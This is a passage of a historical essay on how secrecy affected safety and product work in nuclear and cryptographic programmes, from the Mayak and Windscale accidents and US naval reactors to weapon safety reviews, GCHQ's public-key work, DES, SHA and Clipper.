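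The 1957 explosion at Mayak was chemical. The plant's first method of extracting plutonium left waste full of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate. Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so the dried mixture is an explosive. Radioactive decay also heated the waste, and when the cooling of one storage tank failed, the liquid boiled away and the residue blew up. The explosion released about 20 million curies, roughly a tenth of which travelled beyond the site. Officials evacuated the 1,150 people in the worst area within about ten days. Many people in other contaminated areas stayed for months and ate what they grew.

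The plant changed its process afterwards, so its engineers learned from the accident even though the public wasn't told about it. The news came out slowly outside the Soviet Union. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The US Central Intelligence Agency had known something of it for years and released documents in 1977 in answer to a freedom of information request. In 1982, two analysts at Los Alamos still called it the "alleged" disaster in the title of their study.

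### Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its own bomb. They used graphite as the moderator, and fans cooled them by blowing air through the core and out of tall chimneys. The designers had rejected water cooling partly because a graphite reactor that loses its water can gain reactivity, a weakness the RBMK later shared.

In a graphite reactor, neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and the displaced atoms hold extra energy. In hot graphite, many of them drift back as fast as neutrons displace them. The Windscale graphite ran cool, so the energy built up. If the graphite then warms enough, atoms begin to fall back into place and give off heat, which frees more atoms. Heavily irradiated graphite can in principle store enough energy to raise its own temperature by more than 1,000 °C.

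One of the Windscale reactors unexpectedly released some of the energy stored in its graphite in 1952. After that, the operators released it deliberately at intervals by turning off the fans and running the reactor at low power until the graphite warmed up and the release spread through the core. On 7 October 1957 they began another release in the first reactor. The next morning it seemed to be dying out, so they heated the core again. Their thermometers were in the places that were hottest in normal running, not during a release. Some fuel overheated and its metal casing burst.

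By 10 October, instruments were detecting radioactivity from the chimney. Workers opened an inspection hole and saw the fuel glowing red. They pushed out what fuel they could to make a gap around the fire, then tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. On the morning of 11 October they pumped in water, knowing that it might cause an explosion, and then shut off the air, and the fire went out. It had released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131, which settles on grass and gets into milk, so the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres for several weeks. Later estimates put the eventual deaths from cancer at around a hundred, far too few to detect among cancers from other causes.

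People nearby learned of the danger within days, far sooner than anyone around Mayak did, but the government withheld the explanation. Sir William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, chaired an inquiry that reported before the end of October. He found that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, that there were too few instruments and no proper operating manual for energy releases, and that there was confusion over who was responsible for what. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the report, and in November he issued a shorter account that put more of the blame on the staff's errors of judgement. The full report came out in January 1988.

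Secrecy about the Windscale fire harmed the staff who had fought it. It probably did less harm to safety in the British programme, because the Atomic Energy Authority had Penney's findings and further inquiries led to a reorganisation.

### Did the McMahon Act cause the fire?

American secrecy arguably left the British to learn about graphite by themselves. British scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended most of the exchange. Its definition of "restricted data", quoted by Shapin, included the use of bomb material "in the production of power". The law made no exception for safety, so what American engineers knew about damaged graphite was as secret as a bomb design. Anyone who passed such data on to help a foreign country faced life imprisonment or death.

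The argument has some merit for the reactors' design. The United States had been running large graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, since 1944, and the British began theirs without access to that experience. With it, they might have run the graphite hotter.

The case for blaming secrecy is much weaker for the fire itself. The physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted during the war that neutrons would damage graphite. The British had seen a release of stored energy in their own reactor five years before the fire and had carried out several since, and American scientists discussed irradiated graphite at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Some safety information also got through despite the Act. John Cockcroft, who ran the British research laboratory at Harwell, had insisted on filters at the top of the Windscale chimneys after hearing that radioactive particles had turned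 up around a reactor at Oak Ridge. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust from the fire, though little of the iodine. American data on stored energy would have been useful in 1957, but the operators also lacked the thermometers and manual they needed, and foreign secrecy was not the reason.

### The bombs and the people who lived near them

Secrecy hindered the bomb projects to some extent in every country, but the builders could usually get an exception when it mattered. Oppenheimer held colloquia and got permission for a lecture to the computing staff. Beria had stolen designs and a second team to check the hydrogen bomb. Workers and people living near the plants had nobody who could get such exceptions for them, in the United States as well as the Soviet Union. Hanford released some 700,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, most of it by 1947. This was about 35 times as much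 as the Windscale fire released, and the people downwind found out in 1986.

Haste explains a good deal of the harm, so secrecy was not necessarily the main cause. Nearly 99 per cent of the radioactivity released into the Techa had entered the river by the end of 1951, and the ministry cut its limit for workers from about 30 rem a year in 1948 to 5 in 1970, although Mayak remained as secret as ever. Managers could make a secret plant safer once they had their first bombs and a reason to keep skilled staff healthy, but they had no such reason to protect the villagers.

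In Britain, withholding safety information directly helped the weapons programme. Macmillan was trying to persuade the Americans to share bomb designs again, and feared that Penney's findings on the Windscale fire would make British engineers look incompetent. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and under an agreement signed that July, Britain received American designs. The government had also said nothing about the polonium that the fire released along with iodine. Windscale made polonium for the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb, and official estimates of the harm to the public left it out until 1983.

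## Secret nuclear programmes with their own inspectors, 1948 to 1990

The US Navy built its reactors in as much secrecy as the bomb projects, but it got its ships to sea quickly and has never reported a reactor accident. If the record is as good as it looks, secrecy does not have to ruin safety work or product work.

### Rickover's office

In August 1948 the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer who had studied reactors at Oak Ridge, in charge of a new nuclear power branch. He soon took a parallel post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear technology. He ran the combined office, Naval Reactors, until 1982. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

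The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which Rickover founded, describes in a public handbook how it works. One office is responsible for a reactor from research and design to disposal, and also selects and trains the crews. A small headquarters makes all the major technical decisions, and its representatives watch the work at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf*, then used pressurised water in every later ship, so what engineers learned from one plant usually applied to the others.

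Rickover wanted operators to know why they were doing something as well as what to do. Feynman had made the same argument to the colonel at Oak Ridge. Trainees spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 on classes and supervised work at a real reactor, and they must qualify again on each new ship. Headquarters examines officers before they can serve as engineers. Ships report faults to headquarters, and each submarine's engineer also writes to headquarters every quarter. In Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*, a former engineer recalls that officers still called these reports "Rickover Letters" years after Rickover died.

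These inspectors did not answer to the shipyards and crews they watched, but they answered to the office that had approved the designs, so their review was not fully independent. A committee of experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission provided some outside review by examining the reactor designs in secret. Federal and state agencies also test the harbours for radioactivity.

The secrecy was also only partial. Naval Reactors withheld its designs but has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s, partly so that foreign governments would let its ships into port. It still publishes data on its workers, for example in Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*. According to the handbook, nobody in the programme has received more than 5 rem in a year since 1968. The average worker at Mayak's chemical plant received more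 than twenty times that in 1951.

### How good is the record?

By December 2024 the programme had run reactors for more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and reported no reactor accidents. Civil power stations around the world have had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in about 6,700. A fleet with the same accident rate would run for 7,600 reactor-years without one about a third of the time, so the programme's record is not conclusive evidence that its reactors are safer than civil ones. Warship reactors also have to cope with rapid changes of power and possible battle damage, so matching the safety of power stations would still be an achievement.

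The count also depends on what the Navy calls a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that seawater from a failed pipe had probably damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without enough power to climb. The loss does not count as a reactor accident because the reactor itself had not failed, but Naval Reactors afterwards changed its procedures so that crews could recover power faster.

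Outsiders have praised the programme, though they often relied on what it told them. In a 2003 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), a federal body that oversees nuclear weapons plants, praised its commitment to protecting the public after reading reports that Naval Reactors had supplied. The letter also cited a study by NASA (2003), whose staff had visited to learn how the programme assured safety. Perhaps the best endorsement came from the power companies, which chose the first captain of *Nautilus* to run the peer-review body they founded after Three Mile Island.

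A small fuel failure at sea could probably stay secret, but a large release of radioactivity in a harbour would be much harder to hide from the agencies that sample the water. The claim that there has been no major accident is therefore fairly credible.

### The Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive, and its safety record was terrible. On 4 July 1961 the missile submarine K-19 lost the cooling water from one of its two reactors in the North Atlantic. The control rods had gone in, but the fuel went on producing heat, and the submarine had no backup cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and built one out of spare pipes. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within about three weeks.

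The experimental submarine K-27 used molten lead and bismuth as its coolant. In May 1968 impurities in the metal apparently blocked the flow through one reactor, some of the fuel melted, and nine men died. On 10 August 1985, workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok raised the reactor lid too far and pulled the control rods up with it. This started a chain reaction, and the resulting explosion killed ten people. The navy had already had a similar refuelling accident twenty years earlier, on K-11 in 1965.

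The Soviet nuclear fleet was larger than the American fleet of 152 vessels, according to the abstract of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976), a record of Rickover's testimony to Congress. But it would have had to be many times larger to explain the difference. The Soviet Union was also in a hurry. It sent K-19 to sea to catch up with American missile submarines, and it built several types of submarine at once. Separate design bureaus, a shipbuilding ministry and the navy shared responsibility for them, and no office had Rickover's power over all three.

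Neither navy published its reactor designs, so secrecy towards the public cannot be the main reason that only one fleet had these accidents. Secrecy inside the Soviet navy may have contributed. K-19's survivors had to keep silent, and doctors reportedly recorded their illness as a nervous disorder, which would have made it harder for other crews to learn from them. The Soviet case fits the asymmetry claim, because the fleet grew very large while its safety lagged, but haste and divided responsibility would produce the same pattern.

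Most of what we know about the Soviet accidents came out as the Soviet Union was collapsing, while the American programme still decides what to release about itself. The true gap between the two safety records may therefore be somewhat smaller than the known one.

### Nuclear weapons in fires and crashes

American nuclear weapons are a harder case because engineers inside the secret programme found the dangers early but could not get them fixed.

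In a typical warhead, high explosive surrounds a plutonium core and squeezes it by detonating on all sides at once. In an accident, stray electricity could fire the detonators as they would fire in deliberate use. A fire or impact could also set off the explosive at one point, which might squeeze the plutonium enough for a small nuclear explosion. Even without a nuclear explosion, the blast would spread inhalable plutonium dust over perhaps 100 square kilometres.

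According to the website President and the Bomb, there were 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and early designers assumed that a damaged weapon would fail before it could detonate. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, these were the only two accidents with American warheads that spread plutonium widely. No accident with an American warhead has caused a nuclear explosion.

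In 1968 the Defense Department limited the chance of a weapon detonating by mistake to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident. Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designs the electrical parts of American weapons, began burning and crushing components to see how they behaved. Its engineers found it hard to predict how old weapons would behave in a fire, partly because a charred circuit board can carry current that it would normally block.

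By 1972 the laboratories had designed a way to prevent accidental detonation. They enclosed the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closed only on a coded signal from the crew, and the other only when the weapon experienced the motion of a real flight. Tests showed that an accident would defeat one strong link less than once in a thousand times. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing is less than one in a million. A weak link, such as a capacitor the weapon needs to detonate, was designed to break in a fire before the strong links could. The laboratories also developed an explosive that could withstand an impact at over 1,000 miles per hour without detonating, compared with about 100 for the ordinary kind. It had only two-thirds of the energy per pound, so warheads that used it had to be heavier or less powerful.

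### The letter of 1974

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by the engineer who had run Sandia's weapon safety department, is the best account of what happened next. In late 1973 Bob Peurifoy, who ran weapon development, concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk and wanted to refit the old ones. Sandia's managers turned him down in February 1974. Some argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. The first objection is an example of what Kantrowitz called a cherished error.

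That November, Peurifoy's vice-president, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in a formal letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. He asked it to refit or retire seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next ten years. Until then, he wanted the weapons on alert aircraft only where national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, officials mostly delayed by asking for a detailed safety study of each weapon. Sandia's engineers kept showing visitors the burned circuit boards, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing.

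Sandia found the flaw and designed a repair despite the secrecy, and the news reached the people who needed to know despite compartmentalisation, but the repair was slow. A presidential panel found in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to make the weapons safer but had not started modifying them until 1984. By contrast, the W88, a new submarine missile warhead, went from its main design choices in 1983 into production in six years. Stevens believed that Sandia had never missed a delivery date for a new weapon.

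In these programmes, work on the product went much better than work on safety, although both were secret. Secrecy may have contributed by sparing officials public pressure, but their priorities explain the difference more directly. Policy called for as much safety as operational requirements allowed, and improvements to old weapons competed with new weapons for money. The armed service that used a weapon also chaired the group that reviewed its safety.

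### The Drell panel

Peurifoy worried most about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while they waited on the runway with crews ready to take off. A fire during an engine start, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert for almost ten more years.

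In 1988 a review for the Energy Department, led by Gordon Moe, concluded that "attention to safety has waned". Senator John Glenn heard Peurifoy's briefing during a visit to Sandia in April 1989 and took the matter to the Secretary of Energy. Moe then briefed the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who set up a new safety committee and ordered more studies, but the missiles remained on the bombers. In May 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and the *Washington Post* published the story. About two weeks later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert.

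Congress asked three physicists, Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, to investigate. Their clearances let them see the secret evidence. Foster had once directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he was not a complete outsider. The House Armed Services Committee published their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), except for two parts that stayed classified. Only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the new electrical protection, and 25 per cent had the safer explosive. New three-dimensional computer models showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than their designers had believed. The army had quickly modified the nuclear artillery shells that caused the most concern, which showed that fast changes were possible.

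The panel wanted "red teams" to search each weapon for flaws. Red team members could not belong to the team developing that weapon, and the red team could take unresolved disputes to the two Secretaries. The panel also wanted a standing committee of experienced outsiders and a rule that designers must show a weapon to be safe, rather than find no evidence that it was unsafe.

The usual lesson from these cases is that independent review with authority matters more than publication. The navy's record is good evidence for the importance of authority, since Rickover's office could enforce its standards, but much weaker evidence for the importance of independence. In the weapons case, reviewers found the problem in 1985 and again in 1988 but could not make anyone act. Disclosure seems to have prompted the action that their reports did not. Publication may matter most when nobody inside a programme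 has the power to stop the work.

One episode is limited evidence, particularly because the Cold War was ending and the missiles mattered less in June 1990 than a year earlier. The laboratories also had a new reason to speak openly because, as von Hippel points out, warhead safety had just become their leading argument against a treaty banning nuclear tests. But they did not invent the danger, since Fowler's letter predated that argument by more than fifteen years.

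Later improvements were also easier because the arsenal was shrinking. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, found in the mid-1990s that the panel's concerns had mostly gone away, largely because the government had retired the old weapons. In 1994 officials merged the new safety committee into a more general one, and Stevens thought the review process was becoming seriously ineffective.

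The W88 was the hardest case, because it was new and the navy wanted to keep it. Designers had chosen ordinary explosive so that a missile could carry eight warheads over its full range. Using the safer kind would have meant giving up about 10 per cent of the range, one warhead or some explosive power. The warheads also sat around a rocket motor that could detonate if someone dropped the missile while loading it. The navy kept the design but reportedly began fitting the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, which removes that danger. The panel's detailed assessment is in the classified part of its report, and Stevens left the outcomes of some disputes to a classified version of his history. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the remaining risk was, or whether the navy was right to accept it.

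## Government cipher agencies and public cryptography, 1970 to 1998

Outsiders can sometimes check what a secret cipher agency knew, because academics later made the same discoveries and the agency then released some of its files. Few academics worked on cryptography until the 1970s. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the NSA largely controlled knowledge of cryptography in the United States, and the most advanced techniques were secret.

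### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The cipher machines of the Second World War worked only if sender and receiver already shared a secret key. By the 1960s, the British armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley Park. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate secretly without sharing some secret first.

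Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure phone calls. In the scheme it described, the receiver adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper hears only noise, then subtracts the noise he added. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering whether ordinary ciphers could also work with the receiver taking part in the enciphering. In bed one night, he took a few minutes to prove that they could.

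Ellis's proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, uses three enormous tables that anyone may see. The receiver picks a random number *k*, keeps it secret, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The third table gives the message to anyone who has both *k* and *z*. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has seen *x* and *z* cannot work back to *k*. Nobody could build such tables, but the proof meant that a practical method was worth looking for.

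Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ from Cambridge, found a way in November 1973 to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends the product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *M* and sends back *C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*, the remainder when *M*ᴺ is divided by *N*. Someone who knows *P* and *Q* can easily recover *M*. An eavesdropper would have to factor *N*, and nobody knew a fast way to do that.

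Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which he later simplified. Suppose two people openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23, which is 10. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. The first then works out 17³ mod 23 and the second works out 10⁷ mod 23. Both have calculated 5²¹ mod 23, which is 14, and they can use that number as a key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to find the key.

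Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published Williamson's second method that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, circulated the RSA method in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978. RSA is almost the same as Cocks's method, except that the sender can raise *M* to a smaller power than *N*. GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography more than six years before Diffie and Hellman proposed it, and Cocks's method more than three years before RSA. Its paper on Williamson's second method came only three months before Diffie and Hellman's, although Williamson had thought of the method earlier.

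GCHQ announced all this in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Campbell reported a historian's complaint that the agency had released only its own electronic copies of an incomplete set of papers. Diffie nevertheless accepted GCHQ's claim. In 2016 GCHQ published facsimiles of Ellis's two papers from 1970.

### Why GCHQ left it unused

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its use. An army distributes keys down its chain of command and rarely needs to write secretly to strangers, but businesses do so all the time. He also thought that GCHQ had missed digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove who sent a message. He was probably right about signatures but wrong to say that GCHQ did not see its discovery as a way to manage keys, since key management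 was the problem Ellis had set out to solve.

Expensive computer processing also made early development difficult, according to *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech Hannigan (2016) gave as director of GCHQ. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He meant to use up one bit of key for each bit of message, which would have been very slow. But 1,600 bits would have made 28 keys for the 56-bit cipher that American banks were about to adopt. People now use his method to agree on a short key for a fast ordinary cipher, and for that purpose five minutes might have been bearable.

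Williamson also had doubts about the theory. He had no proof that his method was secure, and he regretted not knowing enough to follow the published work on how hard such calculations are. Campbell points out that an academic in his position could have asked any expert in the world. After the American papers came out, many experts examined such schemes, and some failed. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published one based on a different problem, and Shamir broke it in 1982. RSA survived the same scrutiny, which is a large part of why people trusted it.

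Other parts of government that needed the idea did not have it. An American engineer who designed equipment for monitoring nuclear tests told Campbell that he learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This is evidence against the asymmetry claim, because GCHQ's secrecy held back a product at least as much as it held back the search for flaws. Wide use would have required cheap computers and the internet anyway, so secrecy probably delayed the British military by a few years and the public by rather less, since the academics were close behind.

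### DES and differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after a bank asked it to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The NSA, which advised IBM, wanted a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits. The US government adopted DES in 1977 and published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it break the encryption.

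DES enciphers each 64-bit block in sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. DES combines bits with the operation ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by getting the target to encipher pairs of messages, *a* and *b*, whose difference the attacker has chosen. The cipher combines both with the same key bits, *k*, and (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, so the key cancels out and the attacker knows the difference that enters the S-boxes. The S-boxes turn some input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2.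 The attacker follows the likeliest differences from round to round, and a pair that comes out as predicted reveals part of the key.

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained how he and the other designers had defended against it. They allowed no S-box to produce the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, and they arranged the wiring so that differences spread to many S-boxes. The most likely remaining pattern of differences has a probability of about 1 in 234 for every two rounds. An attack on the full cipher needs this pattern to hold six times, which happens for about one pair in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

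Biham and Shamir worked out the attack independently and published it around 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on all sixteen rounds needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. Trying every key takes up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ attempts, but an attacker can do that privately, without getting the target to encipher chosen messages. DES was therefore about as safe as its key length allowed.

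According to Coppersmith, the team kept silent because the attack worked on many ciphers. After talks with the NSA, they decided that publishing the design rules would reveal the attack and deprive the United States of an advantage. His account is credible because outsiders could check that the S-boxes resist the attack. But the silence meant that other designers made ciphers without knowing about the attack. The Japanese telephone company NTT published one called FEAL in the late 1980s, and early public versions of the attack broke it.

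The designers of DES, who worked in secret, did not fully guard against linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in 1993. The attack uses sums of input and output bits that agree more often than chance. It needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. IBM had a rule against such patterns in single output bits. Coppersmith did not recall a rule against patterns in combinations of output bits, though one would have made DES stronger.

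Public critics identified the most serious weakness of DES, its short key, at the start. Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

### The correction to SHA

The NSA treated a flaw in one of its own designs in a similar way. In 1993 the government published the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm, or SHA. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and people usually sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message. If someone finds a collision, two messages with the same fingerprint, a signature on one will also be valid for the other. SHA's fingerprints were 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trying random messages should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

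In 1995 the government replaced SHA with a version that had one small change, saying only that it corrected a flaw. SHA expands each block of a message into eighty words of 32 bits, and the new version rotated each added word by one bit. The French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a likely explanation in 1998. In the original, bits in different positions never mixed during the expansion, so an attacker could plan small changes to a message that would cancel each other out. Their attack needed about 2⁶¹ attempts, roughly half a million times fewer than random trials, and did not work on the corrected version.

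At Oak Ridge, Feynman had insisted that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand. Here users only had to replace one function with another, so the fix protected them even without an explanation. But designers of other hash functions had to wait three years to learn what to avoid. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published an attack on the corrected version, and other researchers produced an actual collision in 2017.

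### Inman and prepublication review

In the summer of 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break the laws on exporting weapons. He appears to have written on his own initiative. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. He conceded that official control of cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War but argued that businesses now needed cryptography too. He presented his students' work himself at a conference that October so that they would not risk prosecution. The next year the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, and the government withdrew both orders after a public outcry.

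Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, preferred to argue his case openly, which was new for the agency. *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*, published in 1979, presented his case to cryptographers in their own journal. That year he warned of "a very real and critical danger" from unrestrained public discussion. The NSA both broke foreign ciphers and protected American ones, and he thought that publication threatened both jobs. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and replace them, or academics might invent ciphers that even the NSA could not break. He did not think scientists were wrong to want to publish, but he said in 1985 that their wish for unrestrained research and the government's need to protect some information inevitably produced tension.

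At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a committee of academics and officials, which proposed a compromise in 1981. Authors could send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them, and the NSA could ask them to make changes or not to publish. Authors were free to refuse, and a panel that included outsiders would give advice on disputes. One committee member, the computer scientist George Davida, who had been the target of one of the secrecy orders, dissented. The NSA objected to only a few papers, and over time most cryptographers stopped sending them. Inman warned scientists in 1982 that if they didn't cooperate voluntarily, Congress might impose something stricter, but no such law followed. The government relied more on its export rules, which limited the encryption that American companies could sell abroad.

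Inman's fears were partly justified. In 1979 the mathematician Robert Kibler predicted in an internal NSA journal that public-key products would make work harder for analysts who were already struggling, and that the agency's technical lead would shrink as the world learned more. Many people did learn more, but *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history Bomgardner wrote for the NSA, concludes that the agency carried on successfully, often with help from academics. Bomgardner is an NSA historian, and outsiders cannot count the messages the agency failed to read, so the size of the loss is unknown.

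### Clipper and Skipjack

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would provide strong encryption while preserving the government's access to criminals' phone calls. The NSA had designed the chip, which would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher with 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's master key, and police with a warrant could ask for both halves.

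Each chip sent a 128-bit field with the call. The field held the key for that call, enciphered under the chip's master key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decipher anything until it had verified the checksum, so users could not simply leave out the field.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same system as Clipper and published his findings in 1994. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a card would accept about one in 65,536 random fields. Blaze calculated that finding one would take about 42 minutes on average. The receiving device would then accept the message, but the police would find nonsense where the key should have been. The delay made the trick awkward for phone calls but not for email. The flaw hurt the government but made users' messages more private,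 so it counts as a failure of the product. Clipper was already very unpopular, and few people outside the government bought the phones.

Critics had objected that nobody could trust a secret algorithm, so in 1993 the government let five outside experts examine its secret Skipjack cipher. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack and said the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. The government also wanted secrecy to stop companies from building compatible devices that lacked police access.

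The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within months, Biham, Shamir and their colleague Alex Biryukov had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. The attack discards any guessed key that would imply an impossible difference between two texts. The one-round margin looks thin. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed, or it may have been lucky. No published attack on the full cipher is faster than trying every key. The secret review therefore reached the right conclusion, although its members had little time and outsiders learned more about the cipher in one summer.

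### Kantrowitz and his critics

When Kantrowitz wrote *The Weapon of Openness* in 1989, GCHQ's discovery and the T attack were both still secret. He took the title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness was a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, an open country gains more from openness than its enemies do. He reasoned that technology advances by trying new ideas and eliminating errors. Insiders usually get a new idea accepted by first persuading people outside their own hierarchy, and secrecy makes that difficult. Secrecy also protects errors that powerful people would be embarrassed to correct.

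Kantrowitz made an exception for emergencies because he thought corruption spreads gradually, as people see others abuse secrecy and get away with it. A new wartime laboratory recruits people used to open science, who may not tolerate such abuse. He was convinced that the United States would have done much worse in the Second World War if it had entered with a mature secrecy system. In Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, reached a similar view in 1982 for a different reason. He thought it was useless to try to keep secrets from the Soviet Union for more than a year, and wanted to release nearly everything after that.

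Kantrowitz wanted small, cheap, open programmes alongside the secret ones, which he did not propose to open. The open programmes would have no access to secrets, so they could not leak any. In missile defence, for example, academics could study how to tell warheads from decoys without knowing which decoys the military had chosen. He took cryptography as his model. Inman had feared that a handful of mathematicians with no secret knowledge would show other countries that their ciphers were weak. If so, those countries' secret agencies were missing things that open research would find, and Kantrowitz asked why the same should not be true of the NSA.

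The NSA could have argued that it was bigger and better than most of its foreign counterparts, and files released since then partly support that claim. The agencies had public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis years before academic researchers did. But GCHQ did little with public-key cryptography, and outsiders discovered linear cryptanalysis and the flaw in Clipper. Open research was worth having even though the secret programmes were very good.

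In a sympathetic review of the essay, Will Bradshaw noted that Kantrowitz gave few concrete examples and fewer sources. He also asked why private companies, which usually develop products in secret, don't fail in the way the essay predicts. Kantrowitz hinted at an answer when he distinguished activities that face public scrutiny or a free market from those that face neither. Customers soon abandon a product that doesn't work, so a company can hardly persist in that kind of error for long. Customers are much worse at noticing a hidden flaw in a cipher, so this answer, if it is right, also gives some support to the asymmetry claim.

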